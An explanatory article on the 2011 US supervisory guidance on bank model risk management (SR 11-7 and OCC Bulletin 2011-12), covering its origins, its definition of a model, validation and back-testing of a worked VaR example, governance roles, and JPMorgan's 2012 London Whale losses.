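# The 2011 US Guidance on Bank Model Risk Management (SR 11-7 and OCC Bulletin 2011-12)

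## Where the guidance came from and what it counted as a model

On 4 April 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance on how banks should build, check, use and govern quantitative models. These are calculations that banks use to score loan applicants, price securities or estimate how much a trading desk could lose. The Federal Reserve issued the 21-page text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), as SR 11-7, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2011-12. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which had adopted the guidance in 2017, rescinded it and issued revised guidance, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

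The three agencies divide the supervision of US banks. The OCC, a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks, which hold federal charters. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks and the state-chartered banks that are members of the Federal Reserve System. The FDIC, which also insures deposits, supervises state-chartered banks outside that system. Each agency employs examiners who visit banks, read their records, question their staff and report any problems they find.

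Supervisory guidance describes what the agencies' examiners look for, but it lacks the force of law. The agencies therefore used "should" on nearly every page, while a footnote used "must" for accounting principles that already bound banks. Guidance still influences banks because the examiners who apply it keep returning. In its news release announcing the guidance, the OCC (2011) said that it expected all national banks to consider the text and change their practices where necessary, and that its own economists and mathematicians would work with the examiners inside the banks.

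### The bulletin of May 2000

Parts of the 2011 text came from a bulletin the OCC had sent national banks on 30 May 2000. Bulletin 2000-16 was nine pages long and explained how to check a model before trusting it. The OCC's *Model Validation* (2000) splits a model into three components. The input component delivers data and assumptions, the processing component turns them into estimates, and the reporting component turns the estimates into information managers can use. An error in any component can make the result meaningless, so the OCC wanted banks to check all three.

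It named three procedures for doing so: an independent review of the model's logic, a comparison with other models, and a comparison of the model's predictions with what later happened. Depending on the circumstances, a bank was to apply any or all of these to each component separately. Mortgage prepayment is an example of an input that banks could check with the third procedure. American homeowners can repay a mortgage early, and the number who do changes with interest rates, so a model that values mortgages needs an assumption about early repayment. The OCC wanted banks to compare that assumption with actual repayments every month. If the actual swings were consistently larger than the projected ones for several months, the assumption was too optimistic.

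The OCC was concerned because it had seen several cases in which managers relied on wrong estimates, or read too much into correct ones, seriously harming the bank's profits and reputation. It had seen many more in which a bank escaped large losses only by luck. It also warned that a modest change to an assumption about future interest-rate volatility could hide a trading loss or a breach of a risk limit, and that senior managers would generally not notice. The OCC conceded that validation was costly, particularly for smaller banks, but called using unvalidated models to manage a bank's risks "potentially an unsafe and unsound practice". That is strong language from a US bank supervisor, since unsafe or unsound practices are grounds for enforcement action under banking law.

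The 2011 guidance kept the three components almost word for word, along with the comparison with other models and real outcomes. In its cover note, *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011), the OCC withdrew the old bulletin but described its elements as "fully consistent" with the new text. The agencies mainly widened the scope to include how a bank develops models, how its staff use the results, and what the board and senior managers are responsible for. They also added a guiding principle, "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The OCC had already asked in 2000 for a catalogue of the bank's models, independent reviewers, and a check by internal audit. The 2011 text has no counterpart to the earlier warning about unsafe and unsound practice.

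### Was it a response to the financial crisis?

To explain the guidance, the agencies cite supervisory and industry experience "over the past several years", the growing use of models for more complex products and for measuring risk across a whole bank, and new capital rules. They never mention the financial crisis in the document's 21 pages, although it discusses the harm that bad models can do and appeared two and a half years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

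Those capital rules came from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of bank supervisors. Under its second framework, Basel II, a large bank could use its own risk estimates to work out how much capital (owners' money that absorbs losses) it had to hold. A flawed model could then leave a bank with too little capital while it appeared to comply. OCC staff made this point in *Model Risk*, an undated article that treats the Basel II requirements as still to come and that a web archive had captured by January 2009. They described model risk as errors in logic, execution and use, and set out three stages of validation: showing that the model is well developed, verifying that it keeps working as expected, and comparing its predictions with outcomes. The same three stages form the core of validation in the 2011 guidance, so the main technical content of the guidance owed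 little to reviews of the financial crisis.

In the OCC's news release, Mark Levonian, the agency's Senior Deputy Comptroller for Economics, attributed most of the model-related problems of recent years to improper use or weak internal governance rather than to failures of the models themselves. "Most car accidents are the fault of the drivers, not the cars", he said. He thought banks had to consider not only whether a model worked technically but also how people were using it.

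Official reviews of the period partly support him. The earliest came from the Senior Supervisors Group, a forum of seven supervisory agencies from five countries that included the Federal Reserve and the OCC. The group questioned eleven large banks and securities firms in late 2007 for its *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). The biggest losses had come from collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). These CDOs pooled mortgage-backed securities and paid the incoming money to investors in a fixed order. Holders of the "super-senior" slice were paid first, so they would lose money only after everyone below them had lost everything.

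Many firms measured their trading risk with value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. Calculating VaR requires data on how much the price of each holding tends to move, but super-senior CDO slices were too new to have a price history. Some firms used the history of Aaa-rated corporate bonds instead, because the rating agencies had given the slices the same top rating. A highly rated company's bond is exposed mainly to trouble at that company, while a super-senior slice had a cushion of junior investors beneath it. As mortgage losses used up that cushion, the slice became more sensitive to each further default. Its price therefore fell faster as conditions grew worse, a pattern that could not have been found in the bond data.

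Several firms then ran stress tests, which estimate what a portfolio would lose in an extreme market, but calibrated them with the same historical data they had used for VaR. The Senior Supervisors Group remarked that these tests gave the firms no new information. At the common setting of 99 percent, losses should exceed daily VaR on about one trading day in a hundred, or less than once a quarter. In the third quarter of 2007, firms reported between two and sixteen such days. When firms recalculated VaR with fresh market data, most of the figures rose by 30 to 80 percent.

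This is good evidence that models misled banks, but it does not show that banks with more models did worse. The firms in most trouble generally had no valuation model of their own for these securities and relied on the rating agencies. The few firms that had built one before the third quarter of 2007 saw the danger early enough to sell or hedge. The weaker firms shared a set of outdated assumptions that, according to the Senior Supervisors Group, "management did not probe or challenge". A second review by the group, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), dealt mostly with how firms funded themselves, but it also listed among their weaknesses arrangements that gave risk takers status and influence at the expense of independent risk managers.

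The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, concluded in January 2011 that financial institutions and rating agencies had embraced mathematical models as reliable predictors of risk, "replacing judgment in too many instances". But it attributed the crisis to human action and inaction, not to "computer models gone haywire". *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the commission's report, is harsher about the models behind CDOs, which it says "proved tragically wrong" because they assumed that good loans in one region would make up for defaults in another. Large CDO arrangers such as Citigroup and Merrill Lynch had believed their own models and kept the supposedly safest slices. The commission also quotes Patrick Parkinson, then head of banking supervision at the Federal Reserve, who called the whole concept of such CDOs "an abomination" and who signed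 SR 11-7 less than three months after the report appeared.

The financial crisis probably explains the guidance's timing and emphasis better than its content. In March 2008 the Senior Supervisors Group promised that national supervisors would review their guidance on risk management and strengthen it where appropriate. Two of the agencies behind that promise wrote the 2011 text. Its emphasis on how people use models, and on whether critics inside a bank have any influence, matches what the reviews found. The definition of a model's parts and the stages of validation existed before the crisis.

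### What counted as a model

The guidance's requirements applied only to calculations that met its definition of a model. The Federal Reserve and OCC defined a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that uses theories, techniques and assumptions from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be partly or wholly qualitative, or based on expert judgment, "provided that the output is quantitative ...".

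A credit score clearly meets the guidance's definition of a model. Its inputs are facts about a borrower, such as missed payments and outstanding debts. A statistical formula weights them to produce a number that ranks the borrower by risk of default. The definition applies whether the bank built the formula or bought it from a vendor.

An expert-judgment scorecard also counts as a model under the 2011 definition, though less obviously. A lending officer might rate a company's management, market position and industry from 1 to 5, then multiply each rating by a fixed weight to reach a total out of 100. The scorecard uses no statistics and every input is an opinion, but it is a model because the weights are assumptions and the total represents the company's credit quality. The definition's clause about expert judgment covers this case. Without that clause, a bank could have avoided the requirements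 by replacing a statistical formula with a panel of experts who fill in numbers.

If the officer writes two pages on the same company and concludes that its management is weak and the loan unwise, that assessment is not a model, because it produces no quantitative estimate. This is true even if it rests on the same opinions and matters more to the decision. In a footnote, the agencies said that qualitative approaches outside the definition should also be subject to "a rigorous control process", but they did not describe one.

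The definition is less clear about calculations that produce a number but arguably no estimate. Adding up the balances of a bank's loans involves arithmetic but no theory, and there seems to be nothing to validate beyond the sum. If the same spreadsheet multiplies each balance by an assumed default rate, it becomes a model. The definition does not depend on size or software, and the agencies singled out spreadsheets and other user-built tools as "particularly prone to model risk".

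### Error, misuse and how much effort to spend

The 2011 guidance defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. The harm could be a financial loss, a poor business decision or damage to a bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve and the OCC both stopped examining banks for reputation risk in 2025.

The first source of model risk is error. A model may produce inaccurate results for its intended purpose because of mistakes in the theory, the choice of sample, the shortcuts that make a hard calculation manageable, the computer code or the data. The second source is misuse, which can do damage even when the model is sound. A bank might apply a credit score built for credit-card customers to small businesses, or keep using a model in the same way after its customers begin to behave differently. In the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk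 Management* (2011), the letter that sent the text to its regional Reserve Banks, misuse also includes misunderstanding a model's limitations and assumptions.

Model error and misuse can be hard to tell apart in practice. The Aaa bond data that misled firms in 2007 were accurate for bonds, and the VaR formula processed them correctly. The episode could be called an error in the inputs or the misuse of a bond-risk model on something that was not a bond. The distinction matters because a bank corrects an error by repairing the model, whereas a misused model may only need someone with the authority to prohibit unsuitable uses.

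The agencies also wanted banks to assess their models together, because checking each one separately can miss what they share. Aggregate model risk arises when one model feeds another, or when several depend on the same data, assumptions or methods. Suppose two models each fail badly in one year out of twenty. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same year once in four hundred years on average. If both depend on the same assumption about house prices and fail whenever it is wrong, they will fail together one year in twenty, and the second model will be no protection when the first fails. Firms whose stress tests and VaR drew on the same price history were in roughly this position.

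The agencies expected banks to match their effort to a model's materiality, meaning how much it affects the bank's decisions and how much harm its failure would do. A bank did not have to examine every spreadsheet as closely as the model that sets its capital. The agencies held that model risk increases with a model's complexity, uncertainty about its inputs and assumptions, the breadth of its use and its potential impact. A community bank with a few models of moderate complexity could do much less than a large bank with many. The OCC had already tied the depth of validation to materiality and complexity in 2000. The 2011 guidance set no dollar threshold and listed no exempt models, so each bank had to decide which models were material, and its examiners had to assess that decision.

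The agencies did not discuss a difficulty with basing scrutiny on risk. A bank's sense of which positions could hurt it comes partly from its models, so a model that understates a risk also looks less important. Super-senior CDO slices seemed to be among the safest assets a bank could own, so a bank that set its level of scrutiny by apparent risk would have given them little. Citigroup's chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a multibillion-dollar holding of mortgage securities with high ratings would "not in any way have excited my attention".

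## How a model was to be built, used and validated

The 2011 guidance covered the technical work on a model in two sections, one on development and use and the other on validation. Both sections are abstract because the agencies wrote them for every kind of model. The example used here is a 99 percent one-day VaR model for a trading desk.

Suppose the desk owns corporate bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise or when investors begin to fear defaults. To offset the interest-rate risk, its traders borrow Treasury bonds and sell them, a position that gains when Treasury prices fall. The daily gains and losses on each position have a standard deviation of $10 million. The prices of the two kinds of bond have a correlation of 0.95, so they nearly always move together. The standard deviation of the combined position, in millions of dollars, is

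√(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.95 × 10 × 10) = 3.16

If gains and losses follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero, the desk loses more than 2.33 standard deviations on 1 percent of days. Its VaR is therefore 2.33 × $3.16 million, or about $7.4 million.

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) studied five large US banks, whose value-at-risk (VaR) models could cover several thousand market prices and rates. Three of the banks used standard historical simulation. This method applies each past day's market movements to today's holdings and takes the loss that is exceeded in only 1 percent of the results.

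### Building the model

Development was to begin with a clear statement of purpose. The desk's model might exist to limit what its traders can lose in a day, and a one-day figure suits that purpose. For capital, however, the eCFR's *Risk-Weighted Assets—Market Risk* (2013), the online text of the federal capital rule for trading risk, requires a bank to use a ten-day VaR. The bank may convert a one-day figure but must justify the conversion. The usual shortcut, multiplying by the square root of ten, assumes that each day's price movement is independent of the last, an assumption that isn't needed for a daily limit.

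The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted developers to document the theory behind a model and explain its mathematics and approximations, including their limitations. They generally expected published research and sound industry practice to support the design. The bell curve in the desk's model needs the most explanation, because extreme days are more common in real markets than the curve implies.

Developers also had to show that their data suited the model. If some of the desk's bonds rarely trade, a developer might substitute the price history of a bond index. The agencies accepted such proxies but wanted banks to identify, justify and document them. Before 2007, some banks used Aaa corporate bonds as a proxy for super-senior CDO slices. Under the guidance, they would have had to write down why the two should behave alike.

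Testing was to cover a range of market conditions, including extreme values that might show where a model stops working. For the desk, the important value is the correlation. At 0.5, VaR is $23.3 million with or without the hedge, and at zero the hedge raises VaR to $33 million. The test is realistic. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes how Treasury yields fell sharply in early 2020 while the extra yield on corporate debt jumped. A desk like this one would have lost money on both positions.

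The agencies called comparison with alternative theories and approaches a fundamental part of sound modelling, so the developer would also have run an alternative such as historical simulation on the same holdings. They warned that a single test is rarely enough, because statistical tests often cannot distinguish a false assumption from a true one. If other models used the output, developers were also to test the effect on those models.

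### Using the results

The agencies welcomed questions from the people who use a model every day, who are well placed to notice its faults, but they also wanted banks to seek criticism from outside the business line. Traders have good reason to complain if their desk's VaR is too high, because it restricts what they can hold, but little reason to if it is too low, because they can then take larger positions and perhaps earn larger bonuses. The errors that users leave unchallenged are therefore likely to be the dangerous ones. Users may also decide that a model is sound because decisions based on it have turned out well, although a badly understated VaR causes no trouble in a calm year.

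The agencies also favoured reports with a range of estimates, which they described as a way to avoid "spurious precision". A single VaR figure of $7.4 million does not show how much the estimate depends on the correlation. If the report adds that VaR would be $14.7 million at a correlation of 0.80, a senior manager who knows no statistics can see the need to ask about the hedge.

A bank can also respond to uncertainty by adjusting the model to give a more severe result. The agencies considered this generally prudent but were wary of banks that merely claimed to be conservative. Suppose the bank raises the desk's confidence level from 99 to 99.9 percent, which increases VaR from $7.4 million to $9.8 million. If the true correlation is 0.80, the standard deviation is twice the estimate, and losses will exceed even the higher figure on about one day in sixteen, rather than the one in 1,000 that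 the new confidence level implies.

An assumption that is conservative in one model can be aggressive in another. For example, a high volatility assumption raises VaR, but it also raises the calculated value of any options the bank owns.

A model that is conservative in calm markets may also stop being so in a crisis. O'Brien and Szerszeń found that before June 2007, banks' average VaRs were roughly twice the losses at the cutoff for their worst 1 percent of days. Part of this apparent margin arose because the reported trading results included fees and interest that VaR did not cover. During the crisis, the same banks' losses exceeded VaR on between 2.7 and 10 percent of days. The published version of the study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), reports that the banks' VaRs were too conservative again afterwards. The agencies said a bank should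 define and measure its conservatism and explain it to users. They added that too much conservatism leads users to discount a model's results, and that conservatism does not excuse a bank from improving the model.

### Approval and the timetable for review

Validation meant checking that a model performed as expected for its design and business use, and it was generally to be done by people with no stake in the result. Riskier models needed more validation before first use. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to bar the model or restrict its use very tightly until the deficiencies were resolved. If they were too severe to fix within the model's framework, the bank was to reject the model.

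A faulty feed of Treasury prices would delay approval of the desk's model. The model would be more likely to be rejected if the desk traded mainly options, because its formula assumes that losses stay in proportion to market movements. Losses on options can grow much faster than the market movements that cause them, and better data would not correct the formula.

A bank sometimes has too little data to validate a model fully, as with a new type of bond. The agencies did not prohibit such models, but they wanted the bank to record the gap, tell users and senior managers about it, and compensate with other controls, such as a low limit on holdings of the new bond.

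After approval, banks were to review each model at least once a year, and more often if warranted, to decide whether it was working as intended and whether the existing validation was sufficient. The review could simply confirm the earlier work or call for more. The agencies also described it as "generally good practice" to put every model through full validation "at some fixed interval", but they didn't specify the interval. They therefore asked for an annual review but not an annual validation, and this distinction later caused disputes. Material changes to a model needed validation before they took effect.

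A federal rule requires banks to validate the models that determine their trading-risk capital and to review them at least once a year. The text that the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC issued together in 2026 keeps the main elements of validation but does not call for an annual review.

### Conceptual soundness

Full validation had three elements, and the first was evaluating the model's design and construction. Validators were to examine the developers' evidence for the theory, data and assumptions, and test further where necessary. They were also to check that any judgment in the design was well informed and consistent with research and industry practice.

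One of their tools was sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input slightly and checking whether the output changes by a plausible amount. If both of the desk's standard deviations rise by 5 percent, VaR also rises by 5 percent, to $7.7 million. If the correlation falls from 0.95 to 0.90, VaR rises by 41 percent, to $10.4 million. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the second result shows that the model depends heavily on a correlation nobody can measure exactly.

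The agencies also suggested changing several inputs at once, because inputs may interact. Doubling the two standard deviations doubles the desk's VaR to $14.7 million, and so does reducing the correlation to 0.80. Together the changes quadruple it, to $29.5 million. A validator who tested them separately and added the increases would expect only $22.1 million. Hedges tend to fail when markets become volatile, so the combined case matters more than either change alone.

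Managers were to have a plan for acting on such results. They could modify the model, rely on it less, limit its use or develop a new approach.

### Ongoing monitoring

The second element began when the model went into use and included process verification, which checks that data, code and reports are working as designed. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) gives examples of errors, such as a bank recording an overseas office's positions incorrectly or a computer dividing by 250 when it should divide by 225. Under the 2011 guidance, only approved people were to be able to alter a model's code, and the bank was to log every change.

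Old data can be as harmful as wrong data. The banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied updated their market histories at intervals from a day to a quarter, with an average lag of about a month. Monitoring was also meant to detect changes in the business. If the desk began to trade options, its model would be operating outside its original scope even if nobody had changed the code.

Benchmarking compares a model's inputs and outputs with those of an alternative. If the desk's model gives a VaR of $7.4 million and historical simulation gives $11 million, someone should find out why. The difference does not prove that the desk's model is wrong, because the benchmark is also an estimate. Agreement can also mislead, because two models that use data from the same calm years can produce similar estimates that are both too low.

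The agencies also expected banks to analyse overrides, cases in which users ignore, alter or reverse a model's output. Suppose the desk's risk manager adds $3 million to VaR before every central bank announcement. If the adjusted figures prove more accurate, the manager knows something the model leaves out. In the agencies' view, frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved the results, were often a sign that the model needed revision.

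### Outcomes analysis and the back-test

The third element compared a model's outputs with actual outcomes, mainly through back-testing. The agencies defined back-testing as a comparison with outcomes from a period that the developers had not used, at a frequency that matched the forecast, so a good fit to the original data could not replace it.

For the desk, back-testing means comparing each day's result with the VaR calculated the evening before. A loss greater than VaR is called an exception. The bank must first decide which result to use, because traders buy and sell during the day and VaR covers only the positions they held at the start. The capital rule uses the gain or loss that would have occurred if those positions had not changed, excluding fees. Abboud and colleagues show that in March 2020 the largest banks had many exceptions on this measure while their actual trading results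 were positive.

Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, a correct 99 percent model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. If each day is independent of the others, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*)

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The chance of no exceptions at all is 8.1 percent. The table uses the Basel Committee's probabilities to compare a correct model with models whose VaR is too low.

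| Share of days on which losses exceed VaR | Average exceptions in 250 days | Chance of five or more | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 2.5 | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 56.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 87.2% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 99.5% | 80.5% |

Any threshold for the number of exceptions risks either rejecting a correct model or keeping a faulty one. A bank that rejected every model with five or more exceptions in a year would reject a correct one about one year in nine. If it waited for ten, it would almost never reject a correct model, but it would usually keep one that produced exceptions three times as often as it should. Under a normal distribution, that model's VaR is about a fifth too low.

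The test is better at finding large errors. If the desk's true correlation is 0.90 rather than 0.95, losses will exceed $7.4 million on about 5 percent of days, and the bank will almost certainly see at least five exceptions within a year. Back-testing the corporate bonds and the Treasury position separately would then help locate the error. If both pass and the combined position fails, the correlation is the likely cause.

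The agencies also wanted banks to check other percentiles. A 95 percent VaR should produce 12.5 exceptions a year, which gives a validator more data than the 2.5 expected from a 99 percent VaR.

VaR is unusually easy to back-test because every trading day produces a new outcome. A model that forecasts defaults over several years may be obsolete before its forecasts can be checked. The agencies wanted banks to track early-warning measures for such models from soon after their introduction, and still back-test them eventually. When a bank adjusted any model, it was to test the old and new versions against the same outcomes. If the new version did no better, it probably needed more work before replacing the old one.

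### Five exceptions in a fortnight

Counting exceptions ignores when they occur. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) distinguishes tests of "unconditional coverage", which check whether the number of exceptions is right, from tests of "independence", which check whether one exception makes another more likely. The 2011 guidance likewise asked banks to look for clusters of exceptions.

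Five exceptions spread over a year could be due to bad luck or a VaR that is slightly too low, but five in two weeks are very hard to attribute to luck. If five exceptions fell at random among 250 trading days, the chance that all of them would land within ten consecutive trading days is about 1 in 256,000. More likely, the market changed and the model did not adjust quickly enough. The desk has also lost more than $37 million in those two weeks, with no time between losses to rebuild its capital or reduce its positions.

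A simple count of exceptions can miss how they cluster in time. In O'Brien and Szerszen's study of five banks, the exception rate at four of them was statistically indistinguishable from 1 percent over the whole period, from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. But nearly all the exceptions at every bank came during the crisis. The rate at those four banks was close to 1 percent only because years with too few exceptions offset the crisis months with far too many.

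A cluster of exceptions does not by itself prove that a bank could have built a better model, but comparing the bank's model with a benchmark can help to settle this. The results differed between the two crises. O'Brien and Szerszen tried GARCH, a statistical method in which large recent movements immediately raise the estimate of volatility. In the 2007–2009 crisis it still produced too many exceptions, but fewer than the banks' own models, and they did not cluster. Faster updating would therefore have helped. In the first quarter of 2020, the best GARCH model that Abboud and colleagues tested had six exceptions on a simple mix of shares and bonds, while the largest banks averaged 6.3 on much more complicated portfolios. Abboud and colleagues concluded that the market was mainly responsible, although they note that banks' habit of setting VaR high may have kept the banks' count down. By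 this comparison, the banks' models were no worse than the alternatives, but none of the models gave an adequate figure, since a quarter should produce fewer than one exception.

The 2011 guidance set no pass mark for any of this. The well-known zones come from the Basel Committee's 1996 framework: green for zero to four exceptions in 250 days, yellow for five to nine, and red for ten or more. They affect US banks through a table in the capital rule, which multiplies average VaR by 3 in the green zone and by up to 4 in the red. Regulators can depart from the table. They froze the multipliers to prevent a $3.3 billion increase in capital requirements, and later disregarded exceptions from 6 to 27 March 2020. The table was still in the rule in August 2026, although the agencies had proposed a revised rule that March, as the law firm Debevoise (2026) describes.

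### Models from vendors

Many banks buy models instead of building them, and vendors often treat the code as a trade secret. The agencies applied the same principles to these models but allowed banks to adapt the methods. A bank was to obtain evidence from the vendor about the model's design, data, test results and limitations. It then had to validate its own use of the product, relying more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking where it could not see the code.

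Those methods can reveal assumptions that a vendor hasn't disclosed. Suppose the desk uses a vendor's VaR model and knows that it relies on the bell curve, but not which correlation it contains. The bank can enter the corporate bonds alone and get $23.3 million, then the Treasury position alone and get the same. When it enters both, the result is $7.4 million. Only a correlation of about 0.95 fits these three figures, and the bank can compare that correlation with its own data. This kind of testing covers only the cases that someone thinks to try, so it may miss errors that appear under other conditions.

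A bank that bought a model from a vendor was to record and justify any settings it changed, and to back-test the model against its own results rather than accept the vendor's results. A small bank could meet these expectations without employing its own model developers, but it still had to choose models that suited its business. Every bank needed a contingency plan in case the vendor closed or stopped supporting the product.

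## Who had to challenge models, and how banks were to govern them

Even correctly run validation tests do not make a bank safer if nobody acts on the results, so the Federal Reserve and OCC relied on effective challenge, meaning criticism from objective, informed people who can get a model changed. In their view, effective challenge depended on a combination of incentives, competence and influence.

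### Incentives, competence and influence

A challenge can fail if any one of these is missing. Suppose the trading desk's VaR of $7.4 million relies on a correlation of 0.95, which is too high. A skilled and senior validator may notice this but keep quiet because the validator's bonus comes from the desk's profits. To address this, the agencies called for separating validators from developers and tying validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their reviews.

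The agencies wanted validators to know both the mathematics of a model and the business that used it. A validator with no stake in a trading desk may still know too little about bonds to realise that the desk's hedge can fail. That validator would find the arithmetic correct and approve the model.

A capable and disinterested validator has little effect if the head of trading ignores the report. The agencies wanted validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to escalate their findings. They also wanted validators to report to someone with enough standing in the bank to get problems fixed. The agencies suggested past cases in which validation had changed a model or its use as evidence of influence. A lack of such cases is hard to interpret, though, because the validators may be powerless or the models may be good.

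The person who understands a model best is usually its developer, who also has the most reason to defend it. The agencies accepted that developers and users might do some validation work most effectively, provided that an independent party reviewed that work critically and carried out further checks. For example, the desk's developer could run the back-test, since the developer already has the price data. An independent reviewer would then ask which days the developer had left out, and perhaps repeat the test on a different period.

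The agencies said that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes". Separate reporting lines could support it but did not prove it. A validation unit that reports to the chief risk officer but approves everything it receives is of little use. At a small bank, the only two people who understand the loan model may work in the same department, yet one can still criticise the other's work seriously. Examiners could look at how clear the documentation was, what problems reviewers had found and what managers had done about them. This is harder than checking a reporting line, because the examiner has to judge the quality of the criticism. In the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC likewise ask for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity".

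### Who was responsible for what

The board of directors was ultimately responsible for model risk and was to set bank-wide standards with senior managers. The board or its delegates were to approve the bank's model policies and review them every year. Directors also had to make sure that model risk stayed within the level they would accept, and order changes if it did not.

Boards generally delegated the daily work to senior managers, who were to write the policies, assign competent staff, ensure that effective challenge took place, and act promptly on what validators and auditors found. They also had to report regularly to the board on significant model risk, for individual models and in total.

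Each model was to have an owner, usually in the business unit that used it, who would answer for the model's use and performance. A trading desk, for example, would own its VaR model. The owner was to make sure the model had passed validation, promptly tell the control staff about any new or changed model, and give validators all the information they needed. An owner might prefer not to report some changes, so the bank could not rely on the owner alone.

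Control staff measured risk, monitored limits and managed the independent validation. The agencies wanted them to have the authority to restrict a model's use. Control staff could also temporarily allow a model to be used before its validation was complete, but that power needed its own check, such as a deadline for finishing the validation or a limit on the model's use in the meantime.

The guidance asked internal auditors to judge whether a bank's model risk management worked, without repeating the validators' tests. They were to check that model owners and control staff followed the bank's policies, that validations happened on time, and that the model inventory was accurate and complete. They were also to assess the validators' objectivity, competence and standing in the bank, and to report their findings on models to the board or its delegate. Auditors who had done validation work were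 not to help assess the overall system.

A bank could hire outsiders to validate models or support its auditors, though it had to weigh their expertise against their fees and the time they would need to learn its systems. It had to agree on the scope of the work in writing and name an employee who could understand and evaluate the results, so it still needed some expertise of its own. That employee also had to track any problems the outsiders found and make sure somebody dealt with them.

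This system is better at catching a bank that skips steps than one that carries them out badly, because each layer examines the mathematics less directly than the one below it. An auditor can confirm that a validator finished on time and that the four problems the validator raised were resolved, without knowing that the validator missed a fifth. The directors then depend on the auditor's summary.

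### The inventory and the documentation

The agencies wanted a specific party to keep an inventory of every model in the bank, including those under development or recently retired. Any variation of a model that needed its own validation was also to have its own entry, cross-referenced to the other versions. The table shows the information the agencies suggested recording, with a possible entry for the trading desk.

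| Information in the inventory | Possible entry for the desk's VaR model |
|---|---|
| Purpose and products | Daily loss limit for corporate bonds hedged with Treasury bonds |
| Restrictions on use | Not suitable for options or for calculating capital |
| Inputs, their sources and any connected models | Daily prices from a vendor; standard deviations and correlation from the past year |
| Outputs and their intended use | 99 percent one-day VaR, for comparison with the desk's limit each evening |
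| Condition and last update | Working properly; new correlation in March |
| Exceptions to policy | Temporary approval for one new type of bond, until June |
| People responsible | Names of the developer and the validator |
| Completed and planned validation | Full validation last October; review next October |
| Period of expected validity | Two years, if the desk's business does not change |

The agencies described these as general guidelines and let the level of detail vary with the model. The inventory was also meant to help a bank assess its aggregate model risk. If a bank discovered that a correlation of 0.95 in one model was wrong, it could search the inventory for other models that used the same data.

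Documentation had to be detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operated, its limitations and its key assumptions. An analyst from another part of the bank, for example, should be able to read the desk's file and explain where the $7.4 million comes from and why the model would not suit options. Documentation mostly helps people other than the developer, such as the validator or whoever takes over the model when the developer leaves. Developers often see little value in writing down what they already know, so the agencies wanted banks to give them an incentive. Validation reports were to open with a clear summary of the model's purpose, the results and the major limitations.

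### JPMorgan Chase and the "London Whale"

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers will default. Its chief investment office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, made the trades. Bruno Iksil, a trader in London, built positions so large that other traders nicknamed him the London Whale. The 2011 guidance had been in force for nine months when the office began to exceed its risk limits.

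According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019), the office exceeded its VaR limit four days in a row in January 2012. It responded on 30 January by adopting a new model, which immediately appeared to cut its VaR by half. The bank later found that it had not implemented the new model properly and returned to the old one.

The bank did not change the office's VaR limits to match the new model. According to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2013), this let the office keep increasing its risk without continuing to exceed the limits. If VaR rises in proportion to the size of a position, a model that halves the measurement allows a position twice as large under the same limit, without anyone having to decide that the bank should take twice the risk. The bank accepted the order without admitting or denying the OCC's findings.

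The approval formally followed the proper process. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a presentation from that July, records that the bank's independent Model Review Group approved the model in late January, and that the bank temporarily raised its firmwide VaR limit in anticipation of the new model's lower figure.

The bank's internal task force published a 129-page report on the losses in January 2013. According to passages quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*, the model's developer reported to a trader who wanted the model approved. On 23 January the trader wrote to the developer to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force found some evidence that the Model Review Group sped up its review because of this pressure.

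The e-mail does not prove that the trader knew the model was faulty, since a trader who sincerely thought the old model too cautious would also have wanted a quick decision while the office was over its limit. But the agencies had anticipated this kind of pressure when they told banks to evaluate the motives behind users' comments on models. The episode also supports their decision to judge independence by actions, because the traders' impatience may have affected the Model Review Group's review even though the group was independent of the investment office.

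The new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next by hand. The reviewers were competent enough to see the problem. They found the calculation "error prone", according to the magazine CFO, but the bank never automated the work. Under the guidance, significant deficiencies were grounds for barring or tightly restricting a model, but this one went into use anyway.

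Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) describes an error in one formula that also lowered VaR. The formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the result half as large as it should have been. The office's VaR also fell by half, but the new model measured risk in a different way too, so the error may not account for the whole reduction.

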